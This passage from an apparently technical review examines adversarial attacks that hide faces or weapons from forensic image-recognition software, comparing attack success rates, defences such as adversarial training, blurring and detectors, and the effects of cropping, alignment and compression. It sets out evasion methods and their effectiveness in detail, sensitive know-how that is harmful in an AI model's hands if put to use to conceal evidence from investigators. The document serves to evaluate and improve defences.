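On average, 4.3% of the unaltered photos already matched the target. For one model and collection, 13.6% did, far above the intended 1%. With only five targets, a single person who resembles many others in that model's embeddings could cause this. These matches don't threaten the main result, but someone testing a weaker attack could easily mistake them for successes.

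Ahmadieh and Karimian show that the method changes the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target, so it is unclear whether the result still counts as an adversarial image. They support its realism with a structural similarity score of 0.981, where 1 means no structural difference from the original. But that score covers the whole picture, including the background that the mask protects, and it doesn't establish that a viewer would still recognise the original person.

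In *STYLEAT*, published in September 2026, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues tested BoundStyle, a dodging attack. It changes a face's latent code in the generator StyleGAN3 until the face's embedding moves away from that of another photo of the same person. They tested seven face models with white-box access, using 216 matching pairs from LFW and 156 from the VGG-Face collection, again with a threshold set for 1% false matches. In a separate study, 181 people judged whether pairs drawn from both collections showed the same person.

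| Size limit on the edit | People who judged correctly | Pairs the models still matched, LFW | Pairs the models still matched, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85% | 99–100% | 97–100% |
| 1 | 65% | 90–95% | 76–85% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 83–89% | 67–81% |
| 2 | 48% | 69–79% | 53–65% |
| 3 | 33% | 40–53% | 32–46% |

The models did better than the people at every setting except the last, which Shapira and colleagues describe as a stress test. There, some models did about as badly as the people. At the two highest settings, more than half of the judgements were wrong, so those edits are closer to a disguise than to an adversarial image. However, an examiner who has spent weeks looking at photos of one suspect might do better than these participants.

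An edit that fools people can still hide a photo from a search and would also get past an examiner who opened the file. But the photo no longer looks much like its owner, who may accept that for a few incriminating pictures but not for a whole camera roll. The edits also take time. Ahmadieh and Karimian needed about 88 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or roughly a day for 1,000 photos. BoundStyle took about eight seconds per image on a workstation card, once the face had a latent code.

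Changes of appearance seem to transfer between models better than noise does. Shapira and colleagues measured transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on models the attacker had not used by its success rate on the model used to make the images. This ratio averaged 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face for BoundStyle, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate, an older attack that also edits faces through a generator. They found that DiffPrivate adds fine noise along with its visible edits, and such noise tends to depend on the particular model.

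### Training a model to resist

A developer can make a face model harder to fool by attacking it during training, a method known as adversarial training. For a model with weights w, the developer solves

minimise over w: the average over training images of [ max L(f(x + η), y), for ‖η‖ ≤ ε ].

L is the training loss, y is the correct identity, and η is the alteration. The inner part finds the alteration within the budget that increases L the most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model identifies the altered face correctly. The developer repeats both parts throughout, which makes training much slower.

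In RobFR, this gave the largest gains of any defence. The median change needed for iterative dodging was 10.3 and 10.6 levels for the two standard versions, compared with less than 1.8 for every ordinary model. The gain was smaller when the researchers limited the ℓ2 norm, which the training had not used. Accuracy on clean pairs fell to about 91% for the standard versions and to between 85% and 89% for four others with losses designed for faces.

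A false match rate of 9% would be a serious problem in forensic work. A search for a suspect on a phone with 20,000 faces of other people would return 1,800 of them. With a tighter threshold, the search would return fewer faces but miss more photos of the suspect, including unaltered ones.

Shapira and colleagues found much milder drawbacks with StyleAT, their defence against changes of appearance. They further trained two ready-made models on clean faces, on faces altered with a fast version of BoundStyle, and on the same altered faces with added noise. Against white-box BoundStyle edits with a limit of 2, the share of LFW pairs that the models still matched rose from 71% to 84% for one model and from 69% to 85% for the other. At a limit of 3, it rose from about 40% for both models to 51% and 54%. The gains on VGG-Face were smaller, and at the highest limit one model improved by less than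 a percentage point.

Accuracy on clean pairs stayed the same or moved by less than one point in either direction. In a set of 156 or 216 pairs, that is a single pair, so the test could easily have missed a modest loss. The one-time preparation took about nine days on a single graphics card, and each training run took about four days on eight cards. A forensic vendor could manage that, but it would have to repeat the training whenever it replaced its face model.

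A defence against one type of alteration often doesn't protect against another. Tong and colleagues retrained their five systems with a defence built for rectangular patches. The VGGFace system then recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers, but face masks still fooled it. On FaceNet, the same defence cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. When Shapira and colleagues applied it to their models, it helped against DiffPrivate but made the models slightly more vulnerable to most BoundStyle edits.

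### Filtering the image first

A less demanding defence changes the image before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels all remove fine detail, which makes up most of an attacker's noise. The cropping and resizing that face software already does can weaken an attack in a similar way.

These filters barely affect ordinary accuracy. In RobFR it stayed at 99.6% with JPEG compression and 99.4% with random resizing and padding. JPEG compression raised the median change needed for iterative dodging to 2.8 levels, but the compressed version was no harder to fool than ordinary models when a slower attack searched directly for the smallest successful change. Random resizing and padding gave better protection against both attacks. Mahmoudifar compared JPEG compression, two kinds of blurring and colour reduction on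 his own system and found that each gave partial protection, with JPEG the best compromise.

Filters such as compression do little against changes to a face's appearance, such as making it look older, because those changes remain after filtering. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, filters raised the share of matched pairs by at most 6 percentage points against BoundStyle, compared with up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, which relies partly on noise.

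A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics compared both kinds of defence. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden test of visa-style photos, with 11,000 pairs showing the same person and 100,000 showing different people. The organisers used a version of ArcFace hidden from the teams to make gradient-based alterations to the test images. They also damaged images more crudely, by adding a grid of black lines or by changing the most significant bit of each colour value, which leaves visible marks.

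The winning team blurred each image slightly before passing it to a FaceNet model. The last-place team used adversarial training. The table shows the success rates of four dodging attacks and the teams' error rates on clean pairs, measured at the threshold where false and missed matches are equally common.

| | FaceNet with blur | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on clean pairs | 4.1% | 39.2% |
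| Gradient attack at several image scales | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| Gradient attack in local patches | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Grid of black lines | 71.1% | 53.8% |
| Changes to the most important bit | 81.8% | 95.0% |

These results don't show that blurring is a better defense than adversarial training. The adversarially trained model had an error rate of 39% on clean pairs, which is not far from guessing, and the two gradient attacks barely raised it, so its result mostly reflects a poor face model. Tremoço and colleagues credit the winning entry's blur, but they didn't test the same model without it. FaceNet may have helped by itself, since it differs so much from ArcFace. A third approach, which used a separate neural network to restore the images, did better than the blur against patches, with a success rate of 27.6%, but its error rate on clean pairs was three times as high.

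None of the entries performed well on the grid or the damaged bits. These changes are easy to produce because they require no knowledge of a face model. They are also easy to notice for anyone who opens the file.

### Detecting altered photos

Software can also flag altered images for manual review instead of trying to match them correctly. The competition had a separate contest for such detectors. The best overall entry missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Another missed 8.7% but flagged only 0.4% of clean images.

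On a phone with 20,000 clean face photos, those two detectors would raise about 690 and 86 false alarms if they performed as they did in the competition. Casual photos that have passed through messaging apps differ a lot from visa portraits, so the real numbers could be much higher. The second detector's main weakness was the black grid, which was not among the ten attacks in its training data. A detector also can't determine who is in a photo, as Shapira and colleagues point out, since a photo with harmless edits can still show the suspect.

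### Attacks designed against the defence

Almost any defence looks good against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who knows that the software blurs each image can include the blur when computing the gradient, to look for a change that survives it. One who expects a detector can add its score to the objective and search for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector. Researchers call these adaptive attacks. Tong and colleagues note that such attacks have broken many defences for face recognition, but that adversarial training has held up. Mahmoudifar warns that tests without adaptive attacks can overstate robustness.

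StyleAT compares an undefended model, RepVGG, with a hardened version on LFW at the highest DiffPrivate setting. The undefended model still matched 38% of the pairs. The hardened version matched 89% when the attacker had made the images against the undefended model, but 50% when the attacker had made them against the hardened version itself. The defence still helped in the second test, but about three quarters of its apparent benefit disappeared.

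The competition didn't include this step, since the organisers made all the altered images without tailoring them to the teams' defences. An attacker who has studied the product may therefore succeed more often than the attacks in the competition did.

Both kinds of test matter for a seized phone. An owner who altered photos before a vendor added a defence could not have designed the alterations to beat it, so the more favourable figure may be fair in that case. But an attacker who obtains a trial copy afterwards can test new alterations against the defence. A vendor that advertises resistance to altered images should report how well its software performs against each attacker.

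## How face detection, cropping and resizing change an attack

The formulas above let the attacker change the exact values that the face model receives. But a photo on a phone reaches the model only after the software has found the face, cropped it and shrunk it to a small fixed size. If the attacker computed the alteration for one crop and the software makes a different one, the model receives a different pattern.

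In the simplified example with 37,632 colour values, the attack worked because every change had the right sign for its position. If the software's crop starts a few pixels further left, each change lands on a different input value, and many of the signs will be wrong. Shrinking can also remove changes completely. If the attack makes one pixel 8 levels brighter and its neighbour 8 levels darker, averaging the two cancels both changes. A smooth change, such as a slight brightening of a whole cheek, survives cropping and shrinking much better.

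### Changing the face detector

Croft and colleagues measured this effect on 3,000 photos from CelebA-HQ, ten for each of 300 people. They used the same face model, ArcFace, to make the alterations and to match the faces, so only the image preparation differed. They compared seven face detectors and four resizing methods under three attacks: LowKey and the momentum method, each with a budget of 8 colour levels, and TIP-IM, with a budget of 12. TIP-IM moves a photo's embedding away from the person's own and towards those of other people.

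One clean photo of each person served as the probe. An altered photo counted as a success if the software no longer matched it to that person's probe. The researchers set the match threshold separately for each detector, so that the software wrongly matched 5% of pairs of different people. The table gives success rates for some of the combinations.

| Attacker's detector | Software's detector | LowKey | Momentum | TIP-IM |
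|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66% | 69% | 84% |
| MediaPipe | MediaPipe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MediaPipe | OpenCV | 22% | 32% | 54% |
| OpenCV | MediaPipe | 95% | 97% | 97% |

Croft and colleagues report a fall of "up to 78%", which is LowKey's drop from 100% to 22%. Because LowKey starts at 100%, this is both a relative fall of 78% and a fall of 78 percentage points.

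When the two detectors were swapped, LowKey succeeded 95% of the time, although the alteration survived about equally well. The average similarity between an altered photo and its clean original was 0.67 when the software used OpenCV and 0.58 when it used MediaPipe. Most of the gap between 22% and 95% therefore probably comes from the thresholds. A stricter threshold misses more photos, altered or not. Croft and colleagues don't report how many clean photos each combination missed, so some of the 95% may be photos the software would have missed anyway.

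Attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every pairing of detectors that crop faces in similar ways, such as MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace. But the overlap between crops is generally a poor predictor of how much an attack weakens. For alterations made with the CenterFace detector, it explained only about 15% of the variation.

### Changing the resizing method

Of the four resizing methods, nearest-neighbour copies a single original pixel into each pixel of the smaller image, while the other three blend several. Croft and colleagues found that a mismatch between the attacker's method and the software's made little difference. LowKey's average similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 in all 16 combinations.

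The exception was the momentum attack made through nearest-neighbour resizing, which barely worked, with similarities between 0.87 and 0.99. Nearest-neighbour resizing ignores most pixels of a large photo, so the attack may have altered only a few scattered ones. That would explain why it failed against methods that blend pixels, but not why it also failed when the software used nearest-neighbour resizing. That one experiment may have been faulty.

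Croft and colleagues then made the attacks less dependent on one crop. At each step, the attacker averaged the objective over nine versions of the photo, five cropped by different detectors and four resized in different ways. Against OpenCV, this raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90%, a gain of 24 points, or 36% of the original rate. The paper reports a gain of "up to 27%", apparently because it divides the 24 points by the new rate. The attacker's detectors came from the same software library as the targets, so the attack was probably optimised against the target's own detector. It could succeed less often against an unfamiliar detector.

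### Limits of the comparison

Croft and colleagues tested attacks only against an unknown detector, but a real attacker usually doesn't know the face model either. They also left alignment out of the comparison, and the CelebA-HQ photos were already aligned, with the face upright and centred. Faces in many forensic photos are less neatly aligned, and software such as FDRI aligns them.

The reported image quality raises another doubt. Croft and colleagues give an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 60 colour levels. But with a budget of 8 levels, the ratio cannot fall below about 30 decibels. Either they calculated the ratio differently, or they altered the images much more than stated, so the success rates are too high for the stated budgets.

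In the main experiment, the researchers also located each face in the clean photo and reused that position for the altered one. Real software has only the altered photo. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered photos, the new face boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93% (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). This small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and the momentum attack's from −0.16 to 0. Both are still very low, so most of these photos would probably remain unmatched, but an attack that leaves similarity closer to the match threshold could fail.

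### When the software aligns the face

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) tested the step that Croft and colleagues left out. It examined how 13 published face-privacy methods were originally evaluated. Only TIP-IM's evaluation detected and aligned the face before matching it. Most of the others shrank the whole photo to the model's input size or cropped it to the detector's box. Protego, described earlier, was tested with the box crop.

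The researchers scored the same altered photos twice, once after shrinking the whole photo and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They made each alteration using three face models and tested it on a fourth, with each of the four models serving in turn as the test model. They set a separate threshold for each way of preparing the photos, at a false match rate of 1%. The table gives the average dodging success rates. TIP-IM could change each pixel value by up to 12 levels and was tested on 300 photos, while the momentum attack was allowed 16 levels and tested on 1,000.

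| Attack | Whole photo | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, fitted to the whole photo | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Momentum, fitted to both | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| TIP-IM, fitted to the aligned crop | 17.8% | 42.9% |

The momentum attack succeeded less than half as often when the software aligned the face. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the preparation at a time. Cropping lowered the success rate by 4.7 points and rotation by 1.5, but resampling the face lowered it by 26.6. Resampling changes both the size of the face and the points at which the software samples the photo. Resizing the whole photo shrinks it from 256 pixels wide to 112, whereas the aligned crop shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112. The face is therefore 1.28 times as large as the attack was designed for.

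The momentum attack weakened because the sampling points moved, not because the size changed. On one model, moving them by half a pixel of the small image, with the size unchanged, cut the attack's success from 66% to 10.5%. In a separate test, aligning the face weakened the attack even when the face was already the expected size, and enlarging it made little further difference. A smoother attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, was sensitive to size instead. Moving the sampling points lowered its success by at most 3.5 percentage points on any model, but on the model from the half-pixel test, its success fell from 95.3% to 71% when the face was 1.28 times the expected size. These results are compatible with Croft and colleagues' finding that the resizing method matters little, because they changed the formula for blending pixels, while Parlayıcı and colleagues changed where the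 software samples the photo and at what scale.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also argue that alignment removes most differences between detectors, because it moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the same positions whichever detector found them. The momentum attack's success rate was about 25% with either MTCNN or RetinaFace. But those two detectors produced very similar crops in Croft and colleagues' test, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that differ more.

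### Two opposite errors in testing

Testing with pre-cropped faces can overstate the danger, because the model receives exactly the image the attacker altered, without a face detector moving or rescaling the alteration first. The RobFR results come from pre-cropped faces. The tiny changes that fooled those models might not have worked if the attacker had altered whole photos and the software had cropped them afterwards.

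The opposite error is to attack a product with images fitted to the wrong crop and conclude that the product is robust. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared two attacks on three newer face models that the attacker had not used. The original momentum attack succeeded on only 0.6% to 5.9% of aligned photos, while the version fitted to both kinds of input succeeded on 39% to 62%. The original attack's low success rates were therefore weak evidence that the models were robust.

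The researchers ran a rough check on a closed system, the online service Face++, by sending it 99 photos altered with the original momentum attack. The attack succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 13% in their aligned test and 72% in their whole-photo test. The fitted version raised this to 56.6%. The smoother attack succeeded 61.6% of the time, compared with 72% in the aligned test, so a realistic crop improves the estimate but doesn't make it exact. Face++ may also use a very different face model from a forensic product.

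The match threshold also has to be set for the crop being used. Many of the earlier papers copied one set of thresholds meant to allow 1% false matches. On whole photos, these allowed between 2.3% and 5.4%, probably because strangers' photos resemble each other more when they include the background. Thresholds this lenient make dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

### Recompression and thumbnails

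The difference between fine and smooth changes also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether alterations survive JPEG compression. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* that compression can greatly weaken alterations to face images because it removes fine detail. They made their alterations more durable by repeatedly shrinking and enlarging the image during the attack.

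Parlayıcı and colleagues found that lowering JPEG quality from the highest setting to 30 out of 100 reduced the momentum attack's success from 55.9% to 28.7%, but the smoother attack's only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Compression alone caused no missed matches among the clean photos. However, this test compared each photo with its own original, which is an easy match, and used whole photos instead of aligned crops.

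Commercial services gave a similar result for LowKey, which smooths its alterations. *LowKey* (2021) reports that JPEG conversion raised the share of altered photos recognised from 0.1% to 0.2% for Microsoft's service and from 2.4% to 3.8% for Amazon's. Both services may have changed since then.

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) warns that an alteration designed to survive JPEG compression at a quality of 50 can fail at 75, even though 75 is milder. An owner who shares a photo through several apps can't easily predict which setting each app will use. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023), which covers images in general, notes that platforms also alter photos in ways other than compression.

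Research on detectors of AI-generated images offers indirect evidence about these combinations. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) simulated a social media upload by shrinking altered images to 75% of their size and compressing them as JPEGs at quality 50. They scored four detectors on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of real and generated images and 50 means guessing. On one set of images, their strongest attack cut the average score from 98 to 4. The attack lost little of its effect after the simulated upload, when the average score was 11.

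A harsher simulation, with blur, added noise, half-size images and stronger compression, brought the score back to 48, but it also lowered the average score on unattacked images to about 71. Ordinary image damage can therefore weaken an attack while making the software less accurate. These scores don't apply to face search, because the detectors look for traces of image generation rather than identity, and Mavali and colleagues did not send the images through real apps in this test.

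Thumbnails shrink a photo even further. If a thumbnail is one eighth as wide and high as the original, each of its pixels may average 64 original ones. Random changes made independently to each pixel would fall to about an eighth of their strength, while a smooth change would keep most of its strength. A search might therefore find a person in a thumbnail but not in the full-size photo. The face could also be too small for the detector to find, in which case the search would miss clean and altered thumbnails alike.

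### Faces the detector misses

An alteration can also stop the software from finding the face at all. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes small changes that made a detector called Faster R-CNN miss nearly every face in a set of cropped photos. The attack still worked after high-quality JPEG compression, but at very low quality the detector found most of the faces again. The detector is old, so the same changes may not work on a current product.

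A face the detector misses has no embedding, so neither lowering the similarity threshold nor using a different probe will retrieve the photo. The software also leaves the photo out of any group it makes of that person's pictures.

A test of identity sorting must therefore count an undetected face as a missed match. Suppose a tester alters 100 photos of one person, and the software detects the face in 80 and matches 60. The miss rate is 40%, but leaving out the undetected faces would lower it to 25% (20 of 80). Misses on the clean copies must be counted the same way, because detectors also fail without an attack, as FDRI's did on some of the laptop photos. If the software misses 10 of the 100 clean copies, the alterations have added 30 percentage points to the miss rate.

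Parlayıcı and colleagues count undetected faces as successful dodges. Croft and colleagues' main experiment reused the face positions from the clean photos, so it could not include undetected faces. Its success rates may therefore be too low for any attack that also disrupts detection.

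## What tests of forensic products have found

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test that ran deliberately altered face photos through a forensic product's face search. Researchers have tested parts of the problem separately. Domingues and Rosário used FDRI to search for real people but didn't alter any photos. Kuppa and colleagues altered pictures of rifles, rather than faces, to fool a commercial service used in forensics. Sanna and colleagues tested a commercial product on faces, including deepfakes, but didn't design any images to defeat it. Microsoft's and Tencent's face services failed against altered faces in RobFR, but neither is a forensic product.

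### Hiding rifles from a labelling service

In 2018, Kuppa and colleagues tested Image Analyzer, an online service whose maker sold it to forensics and computer security companies. A user uploads a picture, and the service returns a score for each of five categories: terrorism, weapons, pornography, gore and drugs. The maker recommended a threshold of 50% and expected a false positive rate of about 1–2% at that threshold.

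The researchers randomly selected 400 pictures labelled as assault rifles from ImageNet, a large public collection used to train image models. They avoided the other categories because the material is sensitive. An attack counted as successful if the original picture would have scored above the threshold but the altered one scored below it.

They first tried four standard attacks, including the one-step and iterative gradient methods described earlier. They used seven open models to make the altered pictures, then sent them to the service, hoping the attacks would transfer. They then tried their own framework, which looks for the parts of a picture that several open models rely on and concentrates the changes there. It also uses the service's responses to choose and adjust the attack. The table shows how many altered pictures got past the service.

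| Open model used to make the pictures | Four standard attacks | The researchers' framework |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.5–7.5% | 97% |
| ResNet-101 | 3.5–10.2% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | 5–17% | 94% |
| VGG-16 | 10.2–14% | 84% |
| Inception v3 | 2–13%, with one attack producing only errors | 97% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 5–11% | 96% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Only errors | 94% |

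The framework clearly worked, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Kuppa and colleagues ran the standard attacks with default settings and say they still wanted to try tuning them. The one-step attack could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. In a separate comparison, the framework could change each value by up to 32 levels, which is an eighth of the full range and four times the limit in many of the face experiments above. If the framework also had a 32-level limit here, some of its advantage came from larger changes rather than a better method.

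That separate comparison was fairer because all three methods could query the service and had the same budget. Two of them estimate the gradient by altering a picture slightly and measuring how the score changes.

| Method | Success rate | Queries | Pictures that produced an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 18% | More than 10,000 | 72% |
| Gradient estimation | 55% | 7,600 | 45% |
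| The researchers' framework | 97% | 856 | 3% |

Kuppa and colleagues don't make clear whether the 856 queries were for each picture or for the whole set. Estimating a gradient from queries usually takes thousands per picture, so 856 per picture seems more likely. But 856 queries for each of 400 pictures would total 342,400, and a test account allowed only 10,000.

At one query per second, someone with a trial copy of a forensic product would need about 14 minutes to make 856 queries for one photo. They could do this for a few incriminating photos, but 1,000 photos would take almost ten days.

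### How far to trust the rifle results

Kuppa and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 original pictures the service flagged, but their other figures suggest that it flagged nearly all of them. If their success rates include pictures the service would have missed anyway, it probably missed very few, because the weakest attack's rate was only 2%. If the rates count only pictures the service originally flagged, it must have flagged at least 97% of the 400, because the framework succeeded on 97%.

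Two of the published percentages, 3.54% and 4.1%, cannot come from exactly 400 pictures. Some pictures may be missing from those tests, perhaps because they produced errors. This would hardly affect the main result.

A bigger problem is that the researchers give no success rate for random noise with the same 32-level limit. The service's scores fell as the pictures became more distorted, so some of the framework's success could come from ordinary damage to the picture. The standard attacks did poorly, which suggests that damage alone wasn't enough, at least with smaller changes.

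Kuppa and colleagues interpret the errors as a sign that the service had detected the alterations but couldn't identify what the pictures showed. They point out that a picture of random noise did not cause an error. Their interpretation is plausible, but the service's documentation describes the error code only as an "error by background service", which could have other causes. If forensic software behaved the same way and listed the affected files, an attack that caused errors would draw attention to the pictures it was meant to hide.

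The pictures also came from ImageNet's training set, so the open models had probably been trained on them. An attack might transfer better or worse with photos those models weren't trained on.

Even with a perfect control, the experiment would not show how well a face search resists altered pictures, because the service decides whether a picture belongs to a broad category and does not compare faces. The researchers could also check the score after each attempt, which a phone's owner can do only with a copy of the product.

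The experiment is better evidence about testing methods. A product's resistance to a few well-known attacks is weak evidence that it would resist one designed for it. A tester who stopped after the four standard attacks would have reported that at least 83% of the altered pictures failed to get through, and might have called the service robust. Parlayıcı and colleagues found something similar with faces on Face++, where an attack fitted to the right kind of crop succeeded about four times as often as the original version.

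### Little research followed

In *SoK: Understanding Anti-Forensics Concepts and Research Practices Across Forensic Subdomains*, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers, selected from 12,853 search results, on techniques meant to obstruct a forensic examination, known as anti-forensics. Forty-two dealt with falsifying or manipulating data and 29 with hiding it, but only three with adversarial examples. They found no papers on attacks against the AI in forensic software. Only three of the 123 were mainly for developers who wanted to test their tools, although attacking one's own product is routine in computer security.

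The review's count is probably too low, because Kuppa and colleagues' experiment seems to fit the empty category exactly. The reviewers may have left it out because they included only papers that explicitly described their subject as obstructing forensics, or because their search of three databases missed it. The search also ended in July 2024, before Sanna and colleagues published their study.

Schneider and colleagues call the risk from adversarial examples "greatly underestimated" and mention software that identifies child sexual abuse material as one place where it matters. Their figures show that researchers have neglected the subject, but not how often anyone attempts such an attack or how often it would work.

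### Testing Excire on difficult faces

Sanna and colleagues tested Magnet AI, which labels content in Magnet Axiom, and Excire Photo AI, the technology inside the X-Ways module. They tested Magnet AI on labels such as nudity, drugs and weapons. It missed the nudity label on some sexual pictures even though a person could easily see what they showed. This could leave an examiner with an incomplete set of pictures, but the finding does not directly apply to face matching.

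The face tests used about 200 images, including deepfakes of actors and photos of actors, a child of two actors, and people before and after surgery. In the search for Brad Pitt, Excire returned 20 pictures, including three real photos of him and two deepfakes.

If the other 15 pictures showed different people, only 15% of the results were real photos of Pitt, or 25% if the deepfakes count as correct. Both figures are poor, but they come from one search for one actor. They also don't measure how many photos of Pitt the software missed, which depends on how many were in the collection.

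It is also doubtful that this search compared faces, since Sanna and colleagues typed in the names instead of marking a face. A photographer who promotes Excire explains in Fstoppers' *The Best Image Manager in 2025?* that its text search does not recognise specific faces. In his example, a user could search for a brother by describing his appearance, but typing his name wouldn't find him.

Searching for a name as famous as Brad Pitt's may still work, but it could also return men with similar hair or clothes. According to Excire's *Search by text prompt*, the quality of the results depends on the wording of the request and the images in the collection. If the software returns the closest pictures it can find, a collection with few photos of Pitt will yield mostly pictures of other people.

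Excire Foto 2025 lets users attach a name to a face and then creates a collection for that person. A name search based on those tags could depend on real face comparisons. But the feature was new in the 2025 version, and Sanna and colleagues published in December 2024, so they probably didn't use it.

A more relevant test would be to mark Pitt's face in an ordinary photo in the X-Ways module, search the same images, and compare the number of real photos of him found with the number in the collection. Repeating the search with other photos of him would show whether the result depended on the choice of probe, as it did for FDRI.

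The other face images test different kinds of difficulty. A child may look like either parent but is a different person, so returning the child in a search for a parent is a false match, like returning the suspect's brother in the invented search at the start. Failing to connect photos of someone before and after surgery is a missed match, because both show the same person. Combining these results into one error rate would hide which kind of error the software made.

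Sanna and colleagues tested the software under distribution shift, not with an attack that searches for the change most likely to cause an error. These results are useful to an examiner because phones contain many old photos and photos of relatives, but they can't show how much worse the software would do against someone trying to defeat it.

### Whether a deepfake should match

Sanna and colleagues consider it a weakness that the software linked some deepfakes to the real actors, because a person could see the difference. Whether this was a mistake depends on the type of deepfake and what the examiner wants to find. A face swap, the most familiar type, puts one person's face into a picture of another. The table shows what an examiner searching for a suspect might reasonably expect.

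| Image | Whose face appears | Reasonable result in a search for the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's face in a picture of someone else | Mostly the suspect's | Return it, ideally with a warning that it may be fake |
| Someone else's face in a picture of the suspect | Mostly the other person's | Leave it out, although clothes or location may still link it to the suspect |
| The suspect's face with a different expression | The suspect's | Return it |
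| A blend of the suspect and another person | Partly each person's | Possibly return it for both, with lower scores |
| An invented face that resembles the suspect | No real person's | Ideally leave it out, although a face search may have no way to tell |

If the two deepfakes of Pitt showed his face on other people's bodies, returning them was arguably correct. The embedding is supposed to capture what a face looks like, and whoever made the deepfakes wanted them to look like Pitt. Software that ignored all such pictures could also miss important evidence. In a case involving fake sexual images, for instance, investigators would want to find every picture with the victim's face in it.

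A better argument for Sanna and colleagues' view is that an examiner who sees a picture in the results might assume that it is a real photo and that the suspect was present when it was taken. Someone could plant a deepfake on the phone to frame the suspect in this way. But if the face search were made less likely to match deepfakes, the examiner might never see the planted picture. It would be better to return the picture and check separately whether it is genuine.

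These matches are also not evidence that someone could hide photos from the software. To hide a photo, an attacker must make the software miss a match, whereas deepfakes and lookalikes in the results are false matches, if they are errors at all. A search that returns them may even be harder to evade, because an attacker must reduce a photo's score further when the threshold is low.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2025), states that the earlier study demonstrated insufficient robustness against presentation attacks such as deepfakes. That claim is too strong, since the earlier study's own subtitle calls it preliminary. "Presentation attack" is also a confusing term here, because it usually means showing something fake to a camera or sensor, such as holding up a printed photo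 to unlock somebody else's phone. A deepfake stored on a seized phone is not being used in this way.

The follow-up paper contains no new test of a forensic product. Its case study uses three chatbots to write code that hides data in images. The paper also updates the earlier claim that only two forensic tools used AI, listing Cellebrite's Inseyets and Oxygen's software alongside Magnet Axiom and X-Ways.

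Sanna and colleagues suggest that forensic AI may lack robustness because its developers have too few images from real cases, and they propose a shared collection of anonymised data. This could help with badly lit photos or changes in appearance. But anonymising a photo normally means removing or disguising the face, which would make it much less useful for training face recognition. Even with more data, developers would still have to decide whether to label a deepfake as a match.

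### A test in progress

FAIR-Lab, a newer framework described by Molinario in *AI Forensics Research*, tests how reliably AI classifies images in forensic work. It separates difficult images from deliberately altered ones. The collection contains 500 pictures of weapons, 500 without weapons, and 500 that are borderline or unlike the other images. Molinario reviewed the pictures by hand, then finalized the collection and kept a record of each file so that others can check that the images have not changed.

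The 1,000 pictures with a clear label, weapon or no weapon, are for testing deliberate alterations, including adversarial attacks and simpler changes such as blurring, resizing, recompression and altered contrast. The plan also includes a test on clean images, which should show how many errors each alteration adds. The other 500 pictures can show how the models perform on unfamiliar material without an attack.

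FAIR-Lab, like the 2018 experiment, is limited to weapons and does not cover identity. Molinario also measures robustness mainly on open models that stand in for forensic software, including ResNet, EfficientNet and CLIP. He plans to evaluate forensic workflows too, but his page has no results yet. Even good results on the open models would not show how a commercial product behaves.

The design could still work for faces if a tester used several photos of each person and ran them through a real product.

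### What vendors have said

No vendor appears to have replied publicly to either Kuppa and colleagues or Sanna and colleagues. There also seem to be no published independent tests that use adversarial images on the face functions of Cellebrite, Magnet Griffeye or Belkasoft products, and no newer test of this kind for Excire. The companies have published mostly advertising.

Forensic Focus' *Belkasoft X Introduces Advanced Facial Recognition Capability To Accelerate Digital Evidence Review* repeats the company's claim that its search "reliably identifies" people despite differences in lighting, camera angle and image quality. These are the right conditions to test, since FDRI had trouble with ordinary casual photos, but the announcement gives no error rates and doesn't mention deliberate alterations. Excire calls the face recognition in the X-Ways module "class-leading" without giving a figure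 to compare with other products.

Oxygen at least cites an outside test. Forensic Focus' *Oxygen Forensic Detective 11.5 Offers Facial Recognition* advertises "industry leading accuracy" as measured by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's accuracy tests are much larger than any that forensic researchers have run on these products, but they mainly measure how well a face recognition algorithm handles photos that nobody has altered to defeat it. RobFR showed that high accuracy on such photos does not make an algorithm robust. The product's accuracy also depends on how Oxygen detects faces and where it sets the threshold.

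Fleischmann announced reductions in X-Ways' false alarms for pills and guns in April and May 2024, before Sanna and colleagues published their study, so the changes weren't a response to it. Because updates like these can change how the software behaves, a test result applies only to the version tested.

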